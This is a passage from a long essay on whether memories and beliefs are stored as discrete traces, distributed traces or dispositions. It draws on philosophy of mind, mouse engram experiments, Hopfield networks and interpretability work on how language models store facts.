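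Schwitzgebel poses a dilemma for anyone who tries to reconcile the two camps by counting a complicated, spread-out process as a stored representation. If representationalists say that a system stores a representation whenever it has the dispositions typical of a believer, they no longer disagree with dispositionalists about anything empirical, and "stored representation" is just a misleading name for a pattern of dispositions. If they instead make specific claims about how the system must be built, then the more specific the claims are, the more likely they are to be false and the less they have to do with what we care about when we say what people believe.

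The dilemma seems right about liberal definitions, and this matters for research on language models. A researcher who says that a model "stores" a fact because it answers questions correctly has only redescribed its answers. The rest of the dilemma should make representationalists cautious, but it doesn't require them to give up their view. A specific claim about architecture is risky because evidence could refute it, and most scientists would consider that a virtue. Schwitzgebel allows that if Mandelbaum's architectural theory were perfectly correct, there would be stronger reasons to use the word "belief" for the states it describes.

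### The program that brought its queen out

In a 1977 review of Fodor's book, Daniel Dennett recalled the designer of a chess-playing program complaining that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This description helped people predict the program's moves. But according to Dennett, nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early", even though it explicitly represented many other things. The tendency resulted from the way its rules worked together. For example, a program that rates positions by how many squares its pieces attack may bring its queen out early because a queen can usually attack more squares than any other piece.

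Dennett became the best-known defender of interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent that has them. An interpretationist can say that the chess program really did want its queen out early, even though no stored item corresponded to that desire. Dennett's view is close to Schwitzgebel's, but it gives conscious experience no special role.

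Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that the queen example does not count against his view. He held that a system can follow a rule without representing it, but must represent the things it thinks about, such as the positions of the pieces. This distinction is reasonable, and it limits what the example shows, because the example is about a policy. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is much more like the position of a piece, since no general policy would lead a system to "Paris" unless something about it had been sensitive to that particular fact.

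The example still shows that a true and useful description of what a system thinks or wants may have no separate counterpart inside it. Another program could play the same way because it contains a rule about moving the queen. To tell the two programs apart, an opponent would have to look inside or change something.

### One hundred sentences

In 1981, Gareth Evans described how to tell which of two structures underlies a speaker's behaviour when either would produce it. Suppose a language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences such as "Anna sings" and "Ben sleeps". A speaker who understands all of them might have 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence. Or she might have 20 dispositions, one for each name and each predicate, and a way of combining them. Her responses to the sentences would be the same either way. W. V. Quine had argued in 1970 that when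 several sets of rules fit a speaker's behaviour equally well, it is unclear what it could mean to say that one of them guides her.

Evans answered that the two speakers differ in how they learn and in how they forget. Suppose a teacher explains the ten sentences that contain "Anna" and the ten that contain "sings", which makes 19 sentences because "Anna sings" is in both groups. A learner who acquires a disposition for each word now has all 20 and should understand the other 81 sentences without further lessons, whereas a learner who acquires a disposition for each sentence should understand none of those 81.

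Loss works the same way. If the speaker with 20 dispositions loses the one for "Ben", she stops understanding all ten sentences about Ben and keeps the other 90. If she also loses the one for "sleeps", she stops understanding 19 sentences in total. The speaker with 100 dispositions could stop understanding "Ben sleeps" and keep the other 99.

These patterns are good evidence, but a stroke might also destroy ten separate dispositions at once because they happened to be next to each other in the brain. Similarly, deleting one neuron in the small two-neuron network damaged its answers about both France and Italy. To support the view that the speaker has a disposition for "Ben", the losses must match the sentences that contain the word, and must do so repeatedly, in different people or after different injuries.

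For Evans, the speaker has a disposition for "Ben" only if a single state of hers helps causally explain how she responds to all ten sentences. A regularity in her behavior isn't enough. His view therefore makes a claim about the categorical basis that Schwitzgebel's doesn't. But it requires much less than Fodor's, because the speaker needn't have an inner sentence that states what "Ben" refers to. It is a middle position between representationalism and dispositionalism, on which the architecture matters but needn't consist of sentences.

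Evans called the state tacit knowledge, a term philosophers use for rules that guide people who can't state them. He did not think such states were beliefs, because people can use a belief for many purposes. A man who believes a substance is poisonous might avoid it, feed it to an enemy, or take small doses to build up immunity. A rat that has learned to avoid it may be able to do only that. The speaker's state for "Ben" likewise helps her understand sentences and does little else.

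### Common causes in a language model

Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into an explicit causal requirement. When several of a system's transitions from input to output follow a common pattern, he called the system causally systematic with respect to that pattern if it contains a "component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies this requirement to facts in language models.

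Her example is a small network that has learned to complete sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The sentences about the Eiffel Tower's location include "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". The network might have memorised each sentence with its answer, or it might have a single internal factor that links all the sentences about the tower's location to "Paris". An experimenter can find out which by intervening. If there is a common factor, changing it should change the answers to all the sentences about the tower but not those about the Brandenburg Gate. If the network has memorised each sentence, changing one path should affect only one sentence.

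Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions, one of which is that inputs with the same meaning share some property that sends them through the same mechanism. In a network with distributed representations, "coffee" may produce slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no property that all inputs about coffee share. Budding proposes the weaker condition that the model maps inputs with similar meanings to nearby vectors.

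The weaker condition may be unnecessary in some cases. The vector that a language model first gives each token doesn't yet depend on the words around it, so two prompts that contain the token "coffee" start with the same vector for it, apart from any marking of position. The weaker condition is needed for deeper layers and for prompts that mean the same but have no relevant words in common. But nearness is a matter of degree, and nearby vectors don't have to pass through the same mechanism, so most of the evidence for a shared mechanism still has to come from the intervention.

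Budding concludes that at least some language models may have tacit knowledge. Her preliminary support comes from a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues changed weights in a language model so that it gave a new answer about a chosen fact. The model usually gave the new answer to reworded prompts too, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. Budding warns that the effects were imperfect and that the relevant factors may extend over several layers.

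If this interpretation is right, different wordings share a cause, but that cause needn't be in one place. A pattern spread over a million weights could play the same role. Different facts also needn't share causes in the way that Evans's sentences do. Someone who understands "Ben" and "sleeps" in his language can work out what "Ben sleeps" means, but no one can work out the capital of France from knowing what "France" and "capital" mean. A model that correctly answers ten questions about each of ten countries might use one mechanism for everything about France and another for everything about capitals, but it would still need information for each of the 100 answers. An experimenter who changes a model's answer about France's capital should therefore check whether its answers about France's currency and Italy's capital have changed too.

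### Listing what an AI system believes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough. If the concepts of killing and humans are active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. And if it represents that a war has broken out, we need to know whether it believes this or is aiming for it.

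Chalmers's main challenge is thought logging, which means building a second system that lists the first one's attitudes over time. In his example, the log of a chess player lists the player's goal of winning, the probability of 0.8 that the player gives to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square, and its resulting aim to make that move. The idea goes back to the 1970s, when the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone, and the philosopher David Lewis asked how to do so from all the physical facts about the person. Chalmers asks the same about an AI system, given its weights, activations, inputs, outputs, training history and relevant facts about its environment. Researchers can know these far better than anybody knows the physical facts about a human brain.

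A system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a complete thought log would be infinite. Chalmers suggests listing only occurrent attitudes, choosing the most significant ones, or having the log answer queries. The last option is practical, but it brings back Schwitzgebel's dilemma. If a belief goes into the log whenever the system would produce it in response to a query, the log is a record of dispositions, and we can't learn from it how the system stores anything.

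Chalmers locates a network's dispositional attitudes in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. This doesn't assume an inner language and is compatible with any arrangement of the weights. He also proposes "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat could represent the temperature and have a target. This notion helps with an awkward feature of Schwitzgebel's account, which counts feelings of surprise among the signs of belief. Chalmers reports that Schwitzgebel has also introduced a modified notion, "belief*", to set aside questions about consciousness.

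An obvious way to start such a log is to find internal states that represent the world. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) say that theories of representation largely agree on two conditions. The state must reliably carry information about something, and the system must use that information in what it does next. They add that a representation must be able to be wrong, and that many theories explain this by what evolution or training selected the state to do. A doorbell that rings whenever anyone presses the button carries information about the button and makes people go to the door, but we can't say that it rang in error unless we know what it is for.

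Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet the main conditions on representation. Their claim is about activations rather than weights. But they think beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether models have them. They consider models' behavior in games suggestive but not decisive. Millière and Buckner mention that a model's answers can change with the wording of a prompt, which is one reason to doubt that it has such dispositions.

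Goldstein and Levinstein thus give representationalists and dispositionalists different things to look for. A model could have activations that represent Paris as the capital of France and still use this information too erratically to count as believing it. If Schwitzgebel is right about belief, better evidence about the activations wouldn't settle whether the model believes it. Some interpretationists go further and hold that a model's coherent answers justify talking about its beliefs without evidence about its mechanisms.

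### What each view predicts

The arguments have produced four views about what it is for a model to know a fact. The discrete-trace view is that training leaves a state for each fact that can be changed or removed separately. Ramsey, Stich and Garon called this requirement propositional modularity. The distributed-trace view is that training leaves a state for the fact in weights that also serve many other facts. The shared-structure view, which comes from Evans and Davies, is that all the model's answers about the fact have a single common cause, whatever form it takes. The disposition-only view is that knowing the fact consists in the pattern of responses, whatever produces it. These views can overlap. A shared cause can be a distributed trace, and someone who holds the disposition-only view can accept any of the others as an account of what produces the responses.

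Four kinds of experiment could bear on these arguments. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read information from a model's activations. They can ablate a component, meaning switch it off or alter it, to see what the model can no longer do. They can edit the weights to change one of the model's answers. Or they can ask the model questions without altering it.

Several combinations in the table yield no prediction. A trace is in the weights, so a probe can detect its effects during recall but can't show how the weights are arranged. Questioning a finished model can't distinguish the two kinds of trace either, as the two-neuron networks showed. The disposition-only view makes almost no predictions about the inside of a model, as Schwitzgebel intends. Testing it against the other views would be a mistake except where they also make claims about what belief is, and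 no experiment in the table can settle those claims.

| View | Probing | Ablation | Editing | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete trace | The answer should become active during recall. No prediction about whether a simple probe can read it, or about how the weights store it. | Some component or combination of components should exist whose removal costs the model this fact and no other. | A suitable edit should change this fact alone. No prediction about rewordings, unless they all use the same trace. | No prediction for a finished model. During training, the model should be able to gain or lose facts one at a time. |
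| Distributed trace | The same as for a discrete trace. | Removing single units should weaken many facts slightly, or several together. | A crude edit should disturb other facts. A carefully chosen combination of changes might not. | No prediction for a finished model. During training, similar facts should tend to interfere with one another. |
| Shared causal structure | Different wordings of the fact should produce activations with something in common. No prediction about whether a person could interpret it. | Removing the shared cause should affect all wordings of the fact together. No prediction about how many units this involves. | Changing the shared cause should change the answer under every wording and leave other facts alone. | The model should handle new wordings without separate training. Correct answers alone don't show that it has a shared cause. |
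| Disposition alone | No prediction. | No prediction about which parts matter. If the pattern of responses goes, so does the knowledge. | No prediction about where an edit will work. An edit that changes only some responses produces an in-between case. | A model with some of the typical responses will tend to have others, if talk of belief is useful for models at all. No prediction about the cause. |

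## Experiments on brains: can a memory be found?

The psychologist Karl Lashley spent 33 years looking for where the brain stores what an animal has learned. He trained rats on a task such as finding food in a maze, cut out part of the cortex (the outer layer of the brain), and tested them again. In other experiments he operated first and trained the rats afterwards. He needed both because a rat that fails after surgery may have lost either what it learned or something it needs to learn the task. *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (Lashley, 1926) examined how damage at the back of the cortex affected both how rats learned a visual habit and how well they retained one they already had.

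The more cortex Lashley removed, the worse rats did in the maze, but which part he removed made little difference. He called this dependence on the amount removed "mass action". According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he concluded in 1950 that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, and that a trace is not an isolated connection between an input and an output. He found this hard to explain, and W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* recounts his wry remark that the evidence sometimes made him feel that learning must be impossible.

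Lashley's results are evidence against Hooke's picture of one place per idea, but not against stored traces. Suppose a memory depends on only 1,000 cells, scattered evenly through the cortex. Removing any tenth of the cortex destroys about 100 of them, and removing any four tenths destroys about 400. The damage to the memory depends on how much cortex is removed and hardly at all on where. Experiments that cut out cortex therefore can't distinguish this arrangement from one in which every cell in the cortex takes part.

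The maze was also a poor task for locating a memory, and IntroPsych's *how are memories stored* suggests that it was probably the worst Lashley could have picked. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch or the sequence of its own turns, so a rat that loses one of these may still manage with the others. In 1984 David McCormick and Richard Thompson reported on a simpler task, in which rabbits learned to blink at a tone because a puff of air to the eye always followed it. Damage to one small region of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, abolished the learned blink.

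### Tagging the cells that took part

Lashley had to choose tissue by its position. Researchers can now choose cells by what they were doing while the animal learned.

A neuron that has just been very active switches on a gene called *c-fos*. Researchers use mice in which the control region of this gene also drives production of a protein that can turn on another gene, which they deliver to the brain with a virus. The delivered gene makes channelrhodopsin-2, a channel that causes a neuron to fire when blue light reaches it. The drug doxycycline, mixed into the mice's food, blocks the protein that turns this gene on. While the mice are off the drug, any neuron that becomes active enough is tagged, meaning that it starts to make the channel. Tagging stops when the mice go back on the drug. The experimenters can then make the tagged cells fire by shining blue light through an optical fibre,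 a technique called optogenetics. Tagging cells with other proteins lets the experimenters silence them instead.

The tagging period lasts a day or two, so it also catches cells that were active for reasons unrelated to the training.

### Switching on a memory, and making a false one

In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only 2–4% of the main cells are active in any one environment. They first got twelve mice used to chamber A. Then they took the mice off a drug for two days, gave them foot shocks in a different chamber, B, and put them back on the drug. Over the next five days, they returned the mice to A and turned a light on and off in three-minute periods.

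Mice freeze when they are frightened. These mice froze very little in A while the light was off, but about 15% of the time while it was on, well below the roughly 60% typical of mice returned to the place where they were shocked. When Liu and colleagues cut the tagging period to one day, which tagged fewer unrelated cells, freezing rose to about 25%. When they tagged and lit cells on both sides of the brain, it rose to about 35%.

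The experiment included several controls. Mice that went through the same procedure without shocks had a similar number of tagged cells, but the light did not make them freeze. The light also had no effect on mice whose tagged cells made only a fluorescent protein, so light alone did not cause the freezing. Other mice explored a harmless chamber, C, during the tagging period and were shocked in B after it ended. These mice also had a fear memory, but activating the cells tagged in C did not trigger it.

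Freezing shows that a mouse is afraid, but not what it is afraid of. In *Implanting false memories*, Ramirez describes a 2013 experiment that gives better evidence of what the mouse fears. The experimenters tagged the cells that were active while mice were in chamber A. The next day they shocked the mice in chamber B while using light to fire the tagged cells. Afterwards the mice froze in A, where nothing bad had ever happened to them, but not in another chamber, C. In another version with two connected chambers, the mice avoided the one whose tagged cells the experimenters had fired during the shocks.

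The experimenters paired the shock with the activity of certain cells, and the mice came to fear a particular place, so the activity of those cells must carry information about that place. The false association also seems to have competed with the true one, since these mice froze less in B than mice that received the same shocks without the light.

### Memories that natural cues can't reach

An animal that fails a memory test may have failed to form the memory, keep it, or retrieve it. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* points out that we often can't tell which from behaviour alone. In 2015 Tomás Ryan and colleagues, who worked in the same group as Liu and Ramirez, used tagging to find out.

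Ryan and colleagues tagged cells in the dentate gyrus while mice received shocks in chamber B. Immediately afterwards, they injected some mice with salt water and the others with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins and causes amnesia for recent events. The next day, the anisomycin mice froze much less in B than the others. The day after that, the researchers put all the mice in a different chamber for twelve minutes and switched the light on and off every three minutes. Both groups froze equally when the light was on. A day later, the anisomycin mice were still amnesic when returned to B. The light could still evoke the memory eight days after training.

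Ryan and colleagues ran another experiment to test whether firing these cells was frightening in itself. During training, they silenced CA1, a later stage of the hippocampus, which disrupted the formation of the memory. When they later fired the tagged cells, the mice did not freeze.

In normal mice, tagged cells also had stronger synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another) and more spines (the small outgrowths on which many synapses sit) than their neighbours. Tagged cells in the amnesic mice showed neither difference. But in both groups, tagged cells in the dentate gyrus were more likely to connect to tagged cells in the next stage, CA3, than to untagged ones. Ryan and colleagues proposed that this pattern of connections may hold the information, while stronger synapses let natural cues reach it. However, they measured the connections only after training, so some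 of these cells may have been connected before it.

In *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2018) call an engram silent if light can evoke the memory but natural cues can't. They turned silent engram cells into active ones by making the tagged cells grow more spines.

*Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* disputes this explanation. Researchers have restored a memory without light by giving the animal the protein inhibitor again just before the test, and earlier work found that reminders can do the same. If a second dose brings the memory back, it is hard to attribute the amnesia to missing synaptic growth. Perhaps the drugged state becomes one of the cues for recall. This objection concerns why the mice can't remember, and it supports the claim that something survives the amnesia.

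A similar result has been found without an amnesia drug. Mice, like people, tend to forget what happened to them in infancy. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports that mice shocked at 17 days old froze at 63 days old when the experimenters fired the cells tagged in infancy. Mice that had as many tagged cells but had not been shocked did not freeze.

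The amnesic mice had largely lost the disposition to freeze on entering chamber B, but they kept a trace, a state produced by training that could still cause freezing. Someone who identifies the memory with the trace will say that the mice never lost the memory. A dispositionalist can reply that they had forgotten, because freezing when a laser stimulates the hippocampus isn't part of what we ordinarily mean by remembering a place. On either view, a failed recall test doesn't show that no trace remains.

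### Four criteria for an engram

This work suggests four tests of whether a group of cells forms part of an engram: specificity, reactivation, sufficiency and necessity. (*AI Engram* (2026) adapts them to neural networks.)

Reactivation means that cells active during learning become active again when a natural cue brings the memory back. This rules out cells that only helped the animal perceive its surroundings during learning. *Engram neurons* describes work on the amygdala, a region central to fear, in which the rate of reactivation predicted how strong the memory was. But the cells could become active because of recall without contributing to it.

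A sufficiency test rules out cells that are active during recall but don't help cause it. If switching on the cells produces recall without the natural cue, their activity can cause recall. Liu and colleagues got this result in mice by switching on the cells with light, but the light might work through a route that the brain doesn't normally use.

To rule that out, experimenters test whether the cells are necessary by silencing them and presenting the natural cue. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* reports that mice showed less fear when Denny and colleagues did this in the dentate gyrus. A negative result would be harder to interpret because, as Liu and colleagues point out, several parts of the hippocampus may each be able to evoke the same fear. Silencing one of them might then have no effect even if it held part of the memory.

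Specificity requires the cells to serve this memory and not others. Without this test, cells that made mice generally fearful or alert could pass the other three. Mice whose cells were tagged in the harmless chamber C provide some evidence of specificity, because they had learned to fear B but firing the tagged cells did not evoke that fear.

### Triggering a memory without containing it

Cells could meet all four criteria without containing the memory. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* says only that such cells contain part of an engram or at least process it.

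*The search for a hippocampal engram* (Mayford, 2014) illustrates the difference with a phone call in which your mother tells you she has bought a red sports car. Suppose researchers find cells that respond to photos of your mother, and that stimulating them makes you think of her. After the call, the same cells also respond to photos of red sports cars. The researchers have found a representation of your mother and a new cue that activates it. But you learned the link between her and the car, and the change that created this link could be upstream of the cells they stimulated.

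In the control experiments, firing cells tagged in a harmless chamber didn't make mice freeze, so the shocks must have changed something. The change could be in the tagged cells, in their connections to the amygdala, or within the amygdala, since any of these would make a mouse freeze when the tagged cells fire. Liu and colleagues think the dentate gyrus cells hold only the context, which the amygdala has to combine with information about the shock.

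*Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* warns that stimulating tagged cells changes the excitability of other neurons in the same region, so the tagged cells may not cause the whole effect.

In 2018, Robins examined the philosophical significance of these methods using a distinction from Richard Semon. Semon coined "engram" in 1904 and called the process by which a cue awakens one "ecphory." Ordinary memory tests always involve both. Robins argued that optogenetics lets experimenters intervene on the engram without ecphory, which gives them new ways to study false memory and forgetting. This seems right about the anisomycin experiment, where natural cues failed to retrieve the memory but light succeeded. Mayford's difficulty remains, because bypassing the natural cue doesn't show where the learned change is.

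Mayford would require more direct evidence. Researchers would have to identify the change that learning produces in particular cells, then show that blocking this change prevents the memory and that inducing it without training creates one. They would also have to explain how the change alters recall and behaviour. In 2014, Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues came closer to this when they disrupted an artificial memory by weakening synapses and then reversed the effect.

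### Overlapping and changing engrams

How much two engrams overlap depends on the brain region. In Ramirez's mice, the cells activated by two different chambers overlapped by about 1% in the dentate gyrus, no more than expected by chance, and by 30% in CA1. The dentate gyrus is therefore a plausible place for the kind of separate index that Andonovski proposes, at least for chambers that differ clearly. CA1 looks more like the shared storage that worries Robins. But two memories that share cells need not share a trace, because they could depend on different connections between the same neurons.

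Recall also depends on the timing of activity, so a list of the cells involved does not fully describe what it requires. Firing tagged CA1 cells 20 times a second did not evoke a memory, but Ryan and colleagues evoked one by firing them four times a second.

The cells involved also change over time. Mayford describes a study that followed 500 to 1,000 CA1 cells in each mouse over 45 days as it ran along a familiar track. In each session about 20% of the cells responded to particular places on the track, but sessions five days apart had only a quarter of these cells in common, and those thirty days apart only 15%. The shared cells still carried enough information to predict where the mouse was.

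Change in which neurons make up an engram doesn't necessarily undermine the tagging experiments. *Dynamic and selective engrams emerge with memory consolidation* describes a computer model in which neurons join and leave an engram after training. In the model, blocking the original neurons 24 hours after training still prevented recall, and reactivating them caused it.

More recent work in mice suggests that the memory changes along with the cells. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* describes experiments by Ko and colleagues on the new neurons that the hippocampus produces in adulthood. As these neurons reorganised the circuits that held an engram, a precise memory of an event became more general. The memory stayed precise when the researchers prevented the growth of new neurons, and became general sooner when they promoted that growth. A trace left by a single event can therefore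 lose the details that distinguished that event from similar ones.

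## Small networks in which every memory shares the same connections

Neuroscientists can tag the cells that were active while a mouse learned, but they can't measure the strength of every connection between those cells. Anyone can read all the connection strengths in a small artificial network. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network in which all the memories share one set of connections. Its smallest versions are simple enough to work through by hand.

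### Recall as settling into a stable state

Hopfield wanted a memory that returns a whole item when given part of it. His example is a reference to a physics paper. The memory should produce the full reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", and ideally even from the misspelling "Vannier".

The network consists of units that are each in one of two states, which we can write as 1 and −1. (Hopfield used 1 and 0, with the same rule for the weights.) Every unit has a connection to every other unit and none to itself. A memory is a pattern of states across all the units. To store two patterns, X and Y, one sets the weight between units i and j to

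wᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ + yᵢyⱼ

and adds another product for each further pattern. A pattern in which two units agree adds 1 to the weight between them, and a pattern in which they differ subtracts 1.

Recall begins from some starting state, such as a damaged copy of a pattern. A unit picked at random multiplies each other unit's state by the weight between them and adds up the products. It switches to 1 if the total is positive and to −1 if the total is negative. Then another unit does the same. The weights don't change during recall. Eventually the network reaches a stable state, meaning one in which no unit would switch. It has to stop somewhere, because it has a finite number of states and every switch lowers the quantity

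E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where sᵢ is the current state of unit i and the sum covers every pair of units. Hopfield compares this to a particle that friction brings to rest at the bottom of one of two wells.

### Two memories in four units

Suppose a network has four units and stores X = (1, 1, −1, −1) and Y = (1, −1, 1, −1). Its six connections get the following weights.

| Units connected | Contribution of X | Contribution of Y | Weight |
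|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 and 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Only two weights are nonzero, and X and Y contributed equally to both. One makes units 1 and 4 take opposite states, and the other does the same for units 2 and 3. These two weights are enough for the network to recall either memory. If someone holds units 1 and 2 at (1, 1), unit 4 goes to −1 because unit 1 is at 1, and unit 3 goes to −1 because unit 2 is at 1. This completes X. Holding units 1 and 2 at (1, −1) completes Y in the same way.

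Neither memory has a connection of its own. Cutting the connection between units 2 and 3 leaves unit 3 with no input, so the network can no longer complete either pattern. But subtracting Y's column from the weights removes Y alone. This changes all six connections and leaves exactly the weights the network would have had if it had stored only X. X remains stable, but Y does not. As in the two-neuron network for Paris and Rome, a memory can be removed separately even if no part of the network is used for that memory alone.

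The network stored only two patterns but has four stable states. The other two are the negatives of X and Y, (−1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1). They are stable because the weights depend only on whether units agree or differ, which stays the same when every unit switches sign. E is −4 in all four states, so the network settles into the negatives as readily as into X and Y.

A network can be disposed to settle into a pattern without containing a trace of it. A second network that stored the negative of Y instead of Y would have exactly the same weights as the first. Both networks would settle into the negative of Y when started near it, and this disposition would have the same categorical basis in both. But only the second network learned that pattern, so only its weights are a trace of it. Someone would have to know how each network was trained to tell them apart, because their weights and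 their responses to every possible cue are the same.

This difference in history matters for remembering an event, but perhaps not for knowing a fact. If the negative of Y happened to encode a truth, a dispositionalist could say that both networks hold the information equally well.

### How many patterns fit

A stored pattern tends to keep itself stable. When the network is in that pattern, the pattern's own contributions to the weights push every unit towards its current state. The contributions of other patterns push some units the right way and others the wrong way. With few patterns, this interference is too weak to switch a unit, but it grows as more patterns are stored.

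Hopfield measured the effect in networks of 100 units storing random patterns. With five patterns, recall was almost always perfect. With ten, he calculated that each unit had a 0.9% chance of being wrong, so about 40% of patterns would survive without errors. In his simulation, about 60% did. With 15, about half ended with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest turned into something quite different. He put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit, but that figure is for this design and doesn't carry over to transformers.

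Adding patterns beyond the limit makes every stored pattern irretrievable, old or new, unless the network has some way to forget. If each weight is restricted to whole numbers from −3 to 3, for example, new patterns gradually overwrite old ones, and only recent memories stay stable.

Similar patterns also interfere with each other. Hopfield stored eight patterns in a network of 100 units and made two of them similar. When the two differed in 30 units, both were usually stable. When they differed in 20, they usually shifted but stayed distinct, and when they differed in only 10, they often merged. Robins's 2016 argument against distributed traces depends on this kind of blending. X and Y avoid it because they agree in exactly half of their units.

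Larger networks also have stable states that are neither stored patterns nor negatives of them. When Hopfield stored five patterns in 30 units and started the network at random, about 85% of trials ended in one of the patterns or its negative. Another 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning, and the rest ended very close to a stored pattern. A network's settling into a stable state is therefore weak evidence that it learned that state.

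Hopfield also tried storing 500 patterns in 100 units, far beyond the limit. None of them was stable, so the network couldn't retrieve a pattern even when given all of it. But the units switched more slowly at first when the network started in one of the 500 than when it started in an unfamiliar state, and this difference was usually enough to tell the two apart. Learning the patterns had left some effect on the weights, even though the network could no longer recall any of them.

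### From shared connections to the end of belief

Hopfield's units store arbitrary patterns, which needn't have anything to do with belief. Ramsey and colleagues trained a network to judge simple propositions, and used it to argue that if human memory works similarly, nobody has beliefs. They left open whether human memory works this way.

They attribute to common sense a three-part view they call propositional modularity. The first part is that beliefs are functionally discrete. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

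The second part is that beliefs have content, and people who share a belief have something psychologically important in common. If someone believes that snow in the mountains delays the train and learns that there is snow in the mountains, we expect them to conclude that the train will be late.

The third part is that individual beliefs cause thoughts and actions. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief could have led him to that conclusion, and we normally assume there is a fact about which one did, or whether both did.

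Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A, which has 16 input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 73 weights and biases (a bias is a constant added to a unit's input). They encoded each proposition as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for what it has. They trained the network on ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas", until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which weren't in its training set.

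They trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of A and B differ in many places, and none of the differences corresponds to the added proposition. In a traditional model of memory, each proposition has its own node, so one could point to the part that B has and A lacks.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Networks that start training from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn exactly the same propositions. Unless A and B started from the same weights, many of the differences between them may have nothing to do with fish eggs. Still, most of the argument rests on how Network A works, and it goes roughly as follows:

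1. No discrete part of the network stores a particular proposition. Each weight helps to encode many propositions, and each proposition depends on many weights.
2. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular proposition helped to cause its answer on some occasion.
3. Beliefs, as we ordinarily understand them, are discrete states about which this question does make sense.
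4. So nothing in the network could be a belief.
5. If the best theory of human memory turns out to be a network of this kind, we should conclude that there are no beliefs.

The argument applies only to networks meant as theories of how people think. Someone who sees such a network as the hardware that runs a more traditional mind could accept the argument's first step and reject the rest.

The last step needs its own support, because a theory can be badly wrong about something that exists. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were mistaken about the planets, but he didn't show that there were no planets. Chemists concluded that phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to give off, had never existed. Ramsey and colleagues think that beliefs would also turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, because nothing in the new theory would be enough like them, though they admit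 that this is a judgment call.

### Can one memory act without the others?

The second step is the easiest to attack. Forster and Saidel argue in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994) that it assumes that if the nodes and connections encoding one representation are causally active, so is every other representation they encode. They built a network as a counterexample. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

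The four-unit network also shows how the assumption can fail. When units 1 and 2 are held at (1, 1), they send unit 3 a total input of −2. The table shows that X contributed −1 to each of the two weights involved, which accounts for the whole −2. Y contributed 1 to one weight and −1 to the other, which cancel out. The cue therefore completes X entirely because of what X added to the weights, even though Y shares all the same connections.

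Although the network contains only the totals, dividing them into X's part and Y's part tells us what would have happened if the network had learned something different. The cue (1, 1) would still have completed X if the network had stored only X, but not if it had stored only Y. A memory that can be separated in this way can still be distributed, since Y contributes to all six connections.

The philosopher Andy Clark has proposed a test of this sort for beliefs. Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* illustrates it with someone who sees a car crash and calls the emergency services. She wouldn't have called if she hadn't believed there was a crash, but she still would have called if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. So her belief about the crash caused the call and her belief about cats didn't, regardless of how her brain stores them.

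Stich objects that this test fails when a person has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion because of the train, without thinking of the hotel. If he hadn't had the belief about the train, he might have thought of the hotel and reached the same conclusion. The test would then imply that the train belief wasn't a cause, although it was. Stich's objection seems right. Experiments that switch off part of a network or silence cells in a mouse's brain have the same problem, since another part may take over.

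We could try to find out which belief Clouseau used by looking at what was active while he was reasoning. Ramsey and colleagues consider the suggestion that a belief is the distinctive pattern of activation that a proposition produces in the hidden units. They reply that people hold thousands of beliefs for years, such as that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time. They also reject the suggestion that a belief is a lasting disposition to produce such a pattern, because they think the dispositions of a distributed network are too closely connected for one to take effect while another does not.

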